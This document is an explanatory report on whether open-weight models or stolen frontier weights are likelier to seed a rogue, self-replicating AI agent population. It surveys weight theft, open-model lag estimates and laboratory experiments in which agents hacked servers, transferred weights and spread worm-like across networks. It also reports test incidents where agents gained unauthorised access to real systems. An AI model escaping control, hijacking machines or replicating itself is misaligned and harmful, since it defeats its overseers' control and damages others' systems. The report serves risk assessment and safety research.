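# Open Models or Stolen Frontier Weights: Which Is Likelier to Start a Rogue AI Population?

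## What are the two routes by which a rogue AI population could begin?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run, copy themselves and obtain computing power with no person or organisation in control. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. Such a population is still hypothetical, but researchers have studied parts of the idea since 2023. It could begin with an open-weight model, which its developer has put online for anyone to download. It could also begin with a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, stolen from the company that built it. Companies usually keep frontier models on their own machines and sell access to them as a service.

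### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

Both routes start from a trained model's weights, a file of learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training, which sets those numbers, is the expensive part. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

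Anyone who has the finished file skips all of that. RAND listed only two other things a thief would need. One is the architecture, the structure of the calculation that uses the weights, which an attacker might be able to infer from how the weights are organized. The other is computing power for inference, or running the trained model to produce output. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That figure slightly understates the difficulty for a thief, because it assumes machines with enough fast memory to hold the model, and the largest models take up terabytes.

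Whoever holds the weights also controls how the model is used. A developer that sells access can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but someone with the weights can retrain the model, unobserved, until it stops refusing harmful requests.

A developer cannot recall a copy of a model that has left its control. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a reason for countries to manage the misuse of open-weight models together.

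Theft changes who holds the copies but doesn't make them easier to recover. A lone thief might keep the file private, and the police might in principle seize the disks, but the owner could never be sure that no other copy existed. RAND knew of at least one leak, or two on a looser count, of a model among the best of its day, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It regarded such leaks as impossible to undo.

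### What counts as a rogue population

The closest existing thing to a rogue AI population is a botnet. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes botnets as vast networks of devices that malicious operators control and use to send spam, plant malware or flood a company's website with bogus traffic. Many of the devices are poorly secured household goods such as TV boxes and cameras. A botnet has an owner whom the police can arrest, while a rogue population has no owner. Victims might not notice the difference, because it lies in who controls the machines and not in how malicious the activity is. A criminal who installs AI agents on hijacked cameras and directs them is running a botnet. If the criminal goes to prison and the agents keep acquiring machines, they have become a rogue population.

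Ordinary computer worms already spread without anyone steering them, so operating without human control is not enough either. A worm such as WannaCry exploits weaknesses its author chose in advance, and it stops spreading when people patch them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a laboratory worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over and used the models to devise a new attack for each target. The members of a rogue population would need some of this adaptability, or one round of patching would stop them.

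An agent that misbehaves on its developer's own servers is a separate case. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* covers the best-known example, in which agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its most powerful models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

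These were real intrusions, but a developer that still has the only copy of the weights can end them by switching the model off. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as a running example and sorts rogue activity into four types. Two of them, breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments, had happened by October 2026. The other two, full escape and infiltrating organisations from inside, had not, though Sourbut thought they might be near.

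A rogue population need not be a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If fifty copies of a mediocre model ran on rented servers and the cloud company deleted them within a week, they would be a rogue population, but this would not be a loss of control in that sense.

The definition also does not depend on who started the population. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions. A rogue population could come from either or from a mixture, as when somebody launches agents for their own purpose and the agents drift from it once nobody is supervising them.

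### Where the idea comes from

The technical name for the underlying ability is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that earlier went by the name ARC Evals. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. The version in Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, has four parts. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself,

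- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer out of their definition of ARA, so that it would cover cases where the weights had already leaked or been stolen. The definition therefore fits both routes. They tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, on twelve tasks that they thought easier than ARA. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack, with staff intercepting the emails. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of ARA. That finding is three years old, and newer models have since copied themselves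 from machine to machine in simplified tests. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario based on the same idea, branches off in mid-2026 from AI 2027, a well-known forecast in story form, towards a more chaotic future.

### The four links

On either route, four things have to happen in order:

1. **Access.** A working set of weights becomes available outside its developer's control.
2. **Launch.** A person, or the model itself, starts an agent that nobody governs.
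3. **Growth.** The agent obtains computing power and sets up copies of itself there.
4. **Survival.** The copies outlast attempts to remove them.

Access has to happen only once per model, whereas people can attempt the rest many times. A rough formula captures this. Let *A* be the chance that the weights get out, *n* the number of ungoverned agents that people then launch, and *q* the chance that any one of them both grows and survives. The chance of at least one lasting population is then

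*A* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With *A* at 1 and *q* at one in a thousand, a thousand launches give about a 63 per cent chance of starting a rogue population. The formula overstates the chance because it treats launches as independent, when defenders who beat one agent will find similar agents easier to beat. It still shows how the routes differ. For an open-weight model, *A* is 1 and *n* may be large, so the chance depends mainly on *q*. For a stolen model, *A* is well below 1 and *n* may be tiny, but *q* is probably higher because the agents are more capable. If the thief posts the file online, the stolen model effectively becomes an open-weight model and *n* rises sharply.

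**Access** is trivial on the open route. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes how criminals who used to buy illicit AI tools or stolen account keys can instead download GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it themselves. Access is the hard step on the theft route. RAND expected the size of frontier weights to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. The report also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A model might also copy out its own weights, with no thief involved.

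**Launch** looks easy on the open route too, if only because so many people could do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers motives including malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems, but describes how common they are as very uncertain. Lack of skill reduces the number of people who could carry out a launch. One expert told Axios that across the criminal world the ability to use AI at scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

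Anyone able to steal frontier weights has probably spent a lot of money and effort on the theft, and wants to use the model rather than set it free. A stolen model could sit on a government's servers for years without starting a rogue population. Starting one would then probably take an accident, a careless buyer or a second leak.

The open route gets difficult at the **growth** stage. An agent can rent computing power or hijack it. To rent it, the agent must get past identity checks at cloud companies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed among the steps that models could not reliably complete. However, the replication results it charts are for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have long since overtaken. To hijack computing power, the agent must break into machines large enough to be useful and then move the weights there.

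A model's size strongly affects how easily it can be copied and run. A model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and can be copied in about 80 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A two-terabyte model would take nearly two days over the same connection, and then need one or more machines with enough memory to run it. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving even hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One thought it currently infeasible for anything as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to replicate itself.

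The two kinds of model fail at growth for opposite reasons. Small open-weight models fit on many machines but can't replicate reliably. In Anthropic's tests, as Reuters reported them, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks in replication but struggled to complete the whole process. Frontier models are more skilled at replication, but far fewer machines can run them.

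A mixed case avoids part of this trade-off. An escaped frontier agent could use its skill to break into machines and install a smaller downloadable model on them, so it wouldn't have to move its own enormous file. Anthropic's experiments are relevant to part of this scenario because they showed that a malicious agent could pool the computing power of cheap internet-connected devices to run other AI models.

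**Survival** is the step with the least evidence on either route. According to Anthropic's blog post, a replicator spread over many devices would have "no centralized point to shut off". Defenders would at least have the weights of an open model to study, whereas with a stolen model they would depend on the developer, which knows the model well but may not know it was stolen.

### Likelier, more dangerous, earlier

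People who argue about open and stolen weights often have different questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

The likelier route is the one with the higher chance of starting at least one population within a stated period. Which route that is depends heavily on how large and durable a group of agents must be to count as a population. If a few dozen copies lasting a week are enough, open-weight models have the advantage because more people can try. If the population has to last a year against serious opposition, that advantage shrinks because capability starts to matter more than the number of attempts.

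The danger depends on what the agents can do, how many there are and how long they last. A stolen frontier model would be more capable than an open one. But Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that even "low-tech" threats, such as ransomware and blackmail, could do significant harm at the scale of thousands or millions of copies. A large population of moderately capable agents could therefore do more damage than a few highly capable ones that cannot find enough hardware. Either kind of population might also improve itself by buying computing power, retraining itself or training a successor.

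Closed frontier models generally reach a given level of ability first, and open-weight models follow after a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put at less than a year. During that gap, only a model that was stolen from its developer or escaped on its own could start a rogue population at that level. Afterward, anyone could download an open-weight model of similar ability and try. A theft could therefore produce the first rogue population even if open-weight models later produce most of them. If thieves fail throughout the gap, the first population could instead come from a downloaded model. The order matters to defenders because a weak population that came first would give them practice before they faced a strong one.

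## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

The best models that anyone can download are somewhere between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the gap, which is usually called the open-model lag. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it, and it determines how long a stolen frontier model would keep its lead.

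### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The first GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The lag at any ECI score is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model doing so. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged this lag over the period since January 2023 and got 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline figure was "around 3 months".

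The scores are noisy, so Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up when the remaining difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The gap also varied widely around the average. For several weeks in mid-2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

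Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To judge significance, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these reruns.

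This test is lenient, because a model can pass it while probably being somewhat worse than the model it is said to have matched. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the two uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

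Epoch AI described the gap as slightly larger than in its earlier study. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the new estimate of four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and the method had changed. The newer method also counts the time between releases, so the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

### The lag in hacking skills

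The ECI measures general ability, but the lag in cyber skills may matter more for an agent that has to hijack its computing power. Epoch AI has a separate version of its index for these skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the top open-weight model on it in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares it to the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October. GLM-5.3 was already in use by late August, so the lag at its release was probably closer to four or five months.

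The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range for an earlier model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for specialists. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI then ran the models on simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

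Replicating across machines is more like the long attack than the short tasks, which is a reason to prefer the longer lag. But AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled, AISI also could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Neither the open models nor the frontier models faced active defenders on these networks.

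CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, whereas Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in cyber than overall. Which lag is longer evidently depends on the tests and on which model is newest when somebody runs them.

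In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its lag figures, which rested on comparisons with older models, could not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon came close on an important skill, building complete software exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of this kind, as Mythos Preview did. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

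The size of the lag also doesn't show whether the older level of capability was already dangerous. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. If that level of skill is enough to acquire machines, the open route doesn't require a newer model.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

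In 2026, another group of analysts estimated a longer lag for open-weight models. They used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight whose questions were at least partly private. On each benchmark they set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed the following January, a lag of 4.3 months on each. From about 110 such measurements, the analysts estimated a current lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

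The figure for public tests agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's four months, or six under the strict test, so the main disagreement is about private tests. A likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily towards public benchmarks, either by training them on similar tasks or by failing to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI accepts that its estimates may understate the gap for this reason. The analysts suspected that the lag on real work was even longer, because large developers of closed models get more varied data and feedback from paying customers.

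Some of the difference may be an artefact of the testing, though. To keep private questions from reaching a model's developer, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have helped its closed models reach thresholds early. All three benchmarks in the analysts' "reasoning" category were also private, so the longer lag could partly reflect open models' weaker reasoning. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually try more of them.

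Eight to ten months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on unfamiliar problems, though it may be too high. A rogue agent would meet many such problems, including oddly configured machines, failed installations, and defenders who cut off its access, so four months looks too low.

### Is the gap closing?

The same analysts found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found nearly the opposite using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the lag was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The two analyses therefore place the smallest and largest gaps a month apart, both at DeepSeek releases. One good release can cut the lag in half, so any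 trend depends heavily on where it starts.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. An open-weight model matched o1-preview, which introduced models that reason at length before answering, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of reliable agents, after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. However, they measure only the time taken to match the first closed model of each era, and by the agent era the leading companies were releasing a new one every 51 days on average. When Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5 in April 2026, it was still behind several newer models.

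Open-weight releases have continued through the autumn. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, as the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's ranking on 20 October. They also covered DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash and the American company Reflection's Beam. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The smallest current lag on his measure is about three months, close to Epoch AI's average in 2025.

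This supply could slow. According to Brand and Lambert, China's commerce ministry proposed in October that companies seek approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although open-source technology would be approved automatically.

The leading downloadable models have also become very large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, nearly a hundred times as much as those of a 30-billion-parameter model, although developers often store them more compactly. Few hijacked machines could run it. A rogue population that has to run on ordinary hardware would need smaller models, so the relevant lag is how far those models trail the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025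 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance "within a year or less".

### Months and points

On the imaginary graph, the horizontal distance between the two lines is a lag in months, and the vertical distance is a gap in points. If closed models improved at a constant rate, each distance would determine the other. But they improve in bursts, so the lag and the gap can move in different directions.

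DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, a lag of 14 months. Closed developers had spent much of that time making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, and their best new model, GPT-4o, was only about three ECI points ahead of DeepSeek-V2. Between January and May 2026 the average lag was four months, but the average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Open-weight models had fallen further behind on points even though the lag in months was shorter.

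Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is longer than the four-month lag partly because the lenient test treats a near-tie as fully caught up, while the 8-point gap includes every missing point. But the strict test only raises the lag to six months. The remaining difference probably reflects uneven progress, since the time it takes to gain 8 points depends on which two models one compares.

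Closed models have recently improved faster, so each month of lag now means a larger gap in ECI scores. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. By November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2.2 points a month since April. A four-month lag is a gap of between four and five points at the first rate and about nine at the second. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 144 in one edition to 147 in a later one.

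METR found a similar acceleration when it examined Anthropic's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that continues, open-weight developers will have to speed up to keep the gap in points from growing.

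### What the lag means for long tasks

A time horizon is easier to picture than index points. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

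With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier's time horizon is 2^(*L*/3.6) times that of an open-weight model *L* months behind. The last column below divides 27 hours by that factor.

| Lag | Basis | Frontier's advantage | Open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | General index | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 6.5 months | Cyber index | 3.5 times | 7.7 hours |
| 9 months | Private benchmarks | 5.7 times | 4.8 hours |
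| 12 months | Consumer hardware, upper limit | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

Whether the lag is measured as four months or nine matters here, because a model four months behind the frontier can often finish more than a day's work, while one nine months behind can often finish a morning's.

The calculation assumes that a lag measured on other tests also applies to time horizons, which may not be true. METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier. One model is weak evidence, but the result is more consistent with the lag on private benchmarks than with Epoch AI's average.

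A time horizon 3.5 times as long also does not make an agent 3.5 times as good at surviving alone. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the time horizon "does not double the degree of automation", since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take more human work to fix. Some tasks also can't sensibly be handed to an AI unless it succeeds more than 98 per cent of the time. A rogue agent has no human to fix its mistakes, though it can fail on many target machines as long as it succeeds on a few. Replication tests are a better guide than time horizons to whether a given open-weight model can do that.

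### The gap to unreleased models

All of these lags start from a closed model's public release, or at least from its published test results, but a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. Developers also use internal models that they may never release. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it gives this as a second reason why its figures may be too low.

The delay between training and release gives a rough idea of the difference. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got the related model Claude Fable. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag gives 7.7 months, or a factor of about 4.4 in time horizon. Using GPT-4's delay instead gives more than 11 months and a factor of about 8.6. Open-weight developers also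 hold models back before release, but anyone who needs to download a model still has to wait until it is released.

Developers sometimes release a model only to selected partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, so that the partners could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. For months, the most capable hacking model was in use outside Anthropic, but the public could neither download it nor pay to use it.

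Outsiders have little way to measure the current internal gap. METR had unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. The larger gap makes internal models a more attractive target for thieves, whatever their chances of reaching them.

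### Distillation

One way for open-weight developers to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. A company sends a strong model many questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need the strong model's weights, and it can skip some of the trial and error that went into producing good answers, which shortens the lag.

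In July 2026, just before Moonshot published Kimi K3, OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers that Chinese companies could be doing this on a large scale. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet that draws on *The New York Times* and Axios, covers the dispute. The American companies complained that abilities they had paid heavily to develop could reappear in a cheaper model with published weights, which nobody could then withdraw.

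Most of the replies were about what governments should do. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that good Chinese open-weight models should be used and that American companies should be allowed to use them. Twenty-five signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, and OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a general ban. He wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, limits on advanced chips for China and safety tests for all powerful models.

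Nobody in this exchange established how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Moonshot credits its own engineering. According to Xinhua, the company says a new architecture and better training raised its computing efficiency by 250 per cent. Both explanations could be partly true. Distillation is also common among companies that haven't been accused of it. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models.

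A company can distill only a model it can query, which limits how much distillation can shorten the lag. Outsiders could begin learning from Claude Fable when Anthropic put it on sale, but not while it was still internal. If the leading developers keep their best models internal for longer, distillation will do less to close the gap, and a thief who gets one of those models will keep an advantage over everyone else for longer.

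## What have experiments shown about open models copying themselves?

Open-weight models have copied themselves from one server to another in laboratory tests. They transferred their own weights and started the new copy, and in one demonstration each new copy attacked the next machine. In each test the researchers told the agent to spread, and the machines it attacked had planted weaknesses and no active defenders. Under those conditions, success rates rose fast during 2025 and 2026.

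Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights, on another machine. An agent that starts without access to that machine must first hack into it, then install and run a large model there, which is closer to ordinary system administration. Some studies tested only one of these steps, and some copied only part of the agent, so their success rates are hard to compare.

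### Early tests

In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave an agent direct access to the target machine, so it could copy itself there without hacking. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it produced a working copy in 70 per cent of attempts. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, take this result as evidence that open-weight models could already replicate.

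RepliBench, a set of tests published the same year, covered more of the process but never required a model to do all the steps in a row. Its tasks covered obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and staying there. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best closed models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That is a low standard, since a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its tries would meet it.

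### A full copy on a new server

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported tests of both jobs together. Each run used two isolated software environments on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. One environment held the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a web application with a single deliberate weakness. The agent got one instruction, to take control of the target and install a copy of the weights there, and no help after that. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

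The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had stored on the first machine.

| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
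| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |

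The main success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes them more useful for judging an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Refusal rates also varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against one target, in none against another and in 78 per cent against the targets at the last stage.

The samples are small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The interval is about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and about 10 to 33 per cent for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, so the smaller model may not be better at copying itself. It is from a newer generation, though, and it needs only one GPU of a kind that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

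Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the share of runs that ended with a working copy rose from 6 to 81 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from transferring and installing the weights after the hack. Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 and finished with a working copy in 29.

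The open-weight models often failed because file transfers timed out or the agent filled up its context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Air and colleagues attribute these failures to practical problems "rather than capability limits". But the two are hard to separate, because a more capable agent would notice a stalled transfer and try another way.

The comparison between open and closed models is also rough, because closed models did the whole job in one session, while each open-weight model handed the installation to a second agent. Many runs failed at that step. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 12 of them. Better software around the model would probably raise that number without any change to the weights.

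The 81 per cent result for Opus 4.6 fits the mixed case, in which a frontier agent spreads a downloadable model, better than it fits a stolen Claude copying itself. The copy Opus left behind was Qwen, so the next attack would have had Qwen's chance of success. The file it moved was also about 119 gigabytes, much smaller than the largest frontier models.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, but the agent worked out that the model was publicly available. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Open models have a practical advantage here, because every new copy can fetch its weights from a fast and reputable website. Copies of a stolen model would have to get the file from each other, or from wherever the thief had stored it, unless somebody posted it publicly.

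### Copies that make copies

A population needs copies that can reproduce in turn. Air and colleagues saved machines onto which Qwen3.5-122B had successfully copied itself, then started new runs from them against a different target. The success rate was 9 per cent for the second jump and 6 per cent for the third, again without refusals. Given the 19 per cent rate for the first jump, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. The researchers thought that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities. The falling rates don't show that copies deteriorate, because the targets differed between jumps.

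The researchers also ran one chain of self-copying across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Qwen3.6-27B started on the Canadian machine with a single instruction. It took over the next machine, installed itself, passed on the instruction and launched the new copy, which did the same to the next. The chain reached three new machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one run is too few to estimate how often it would happen.

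For a population to grow, each copy must produce more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would need to attack more than three suitable machines, and at 6 per cent, about 16. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that survived for a day might have time for either number of attacks.

The agents in these tests received the address of each target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search the internet for reachable, poorly secured servers with enough GPU memory. Air and colleagues did not test that search, which they think is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication.

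### Spreading through a whole network

A Canadian-led team tested part of the search, though on a small network where every machine was vulnerable. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released an agent from one infected machine, gave it no information about the network, and let it run for seven days.

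On average the agent took control of 23.1 machines and placed copies on 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network, with a spread of 3.2 around that average. Some runs reached seven generations of copies. Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take control worked. The failures usually happened because the agent had the right idea but wrote faulty code. But the copies kept trying and shared what they had learned, and later copies often took control of machines that earlier ones had failed to take.

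This matters for the open route because the population's fate then depends less on its members' skill. A mediocre agent that can fail ten times without consequences will still get into many systems. It can keep retrying only while failed attempts alert nobody, and this network had nobody to alert.

The number 20.4 counts copies of the agent's software, which plans attacks, keeps notes and runs commands, not copies of the model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to represent computers with GPUs, and an agent on any other machine had to send its queries to a model elsewhere. Because the team had only 30 GPUs for all its simulated networks, a shared pool handled all the agents' queries in every run, so the main experiment never tested whether the agent could install a model. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the agent installed a model in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8 per cent.

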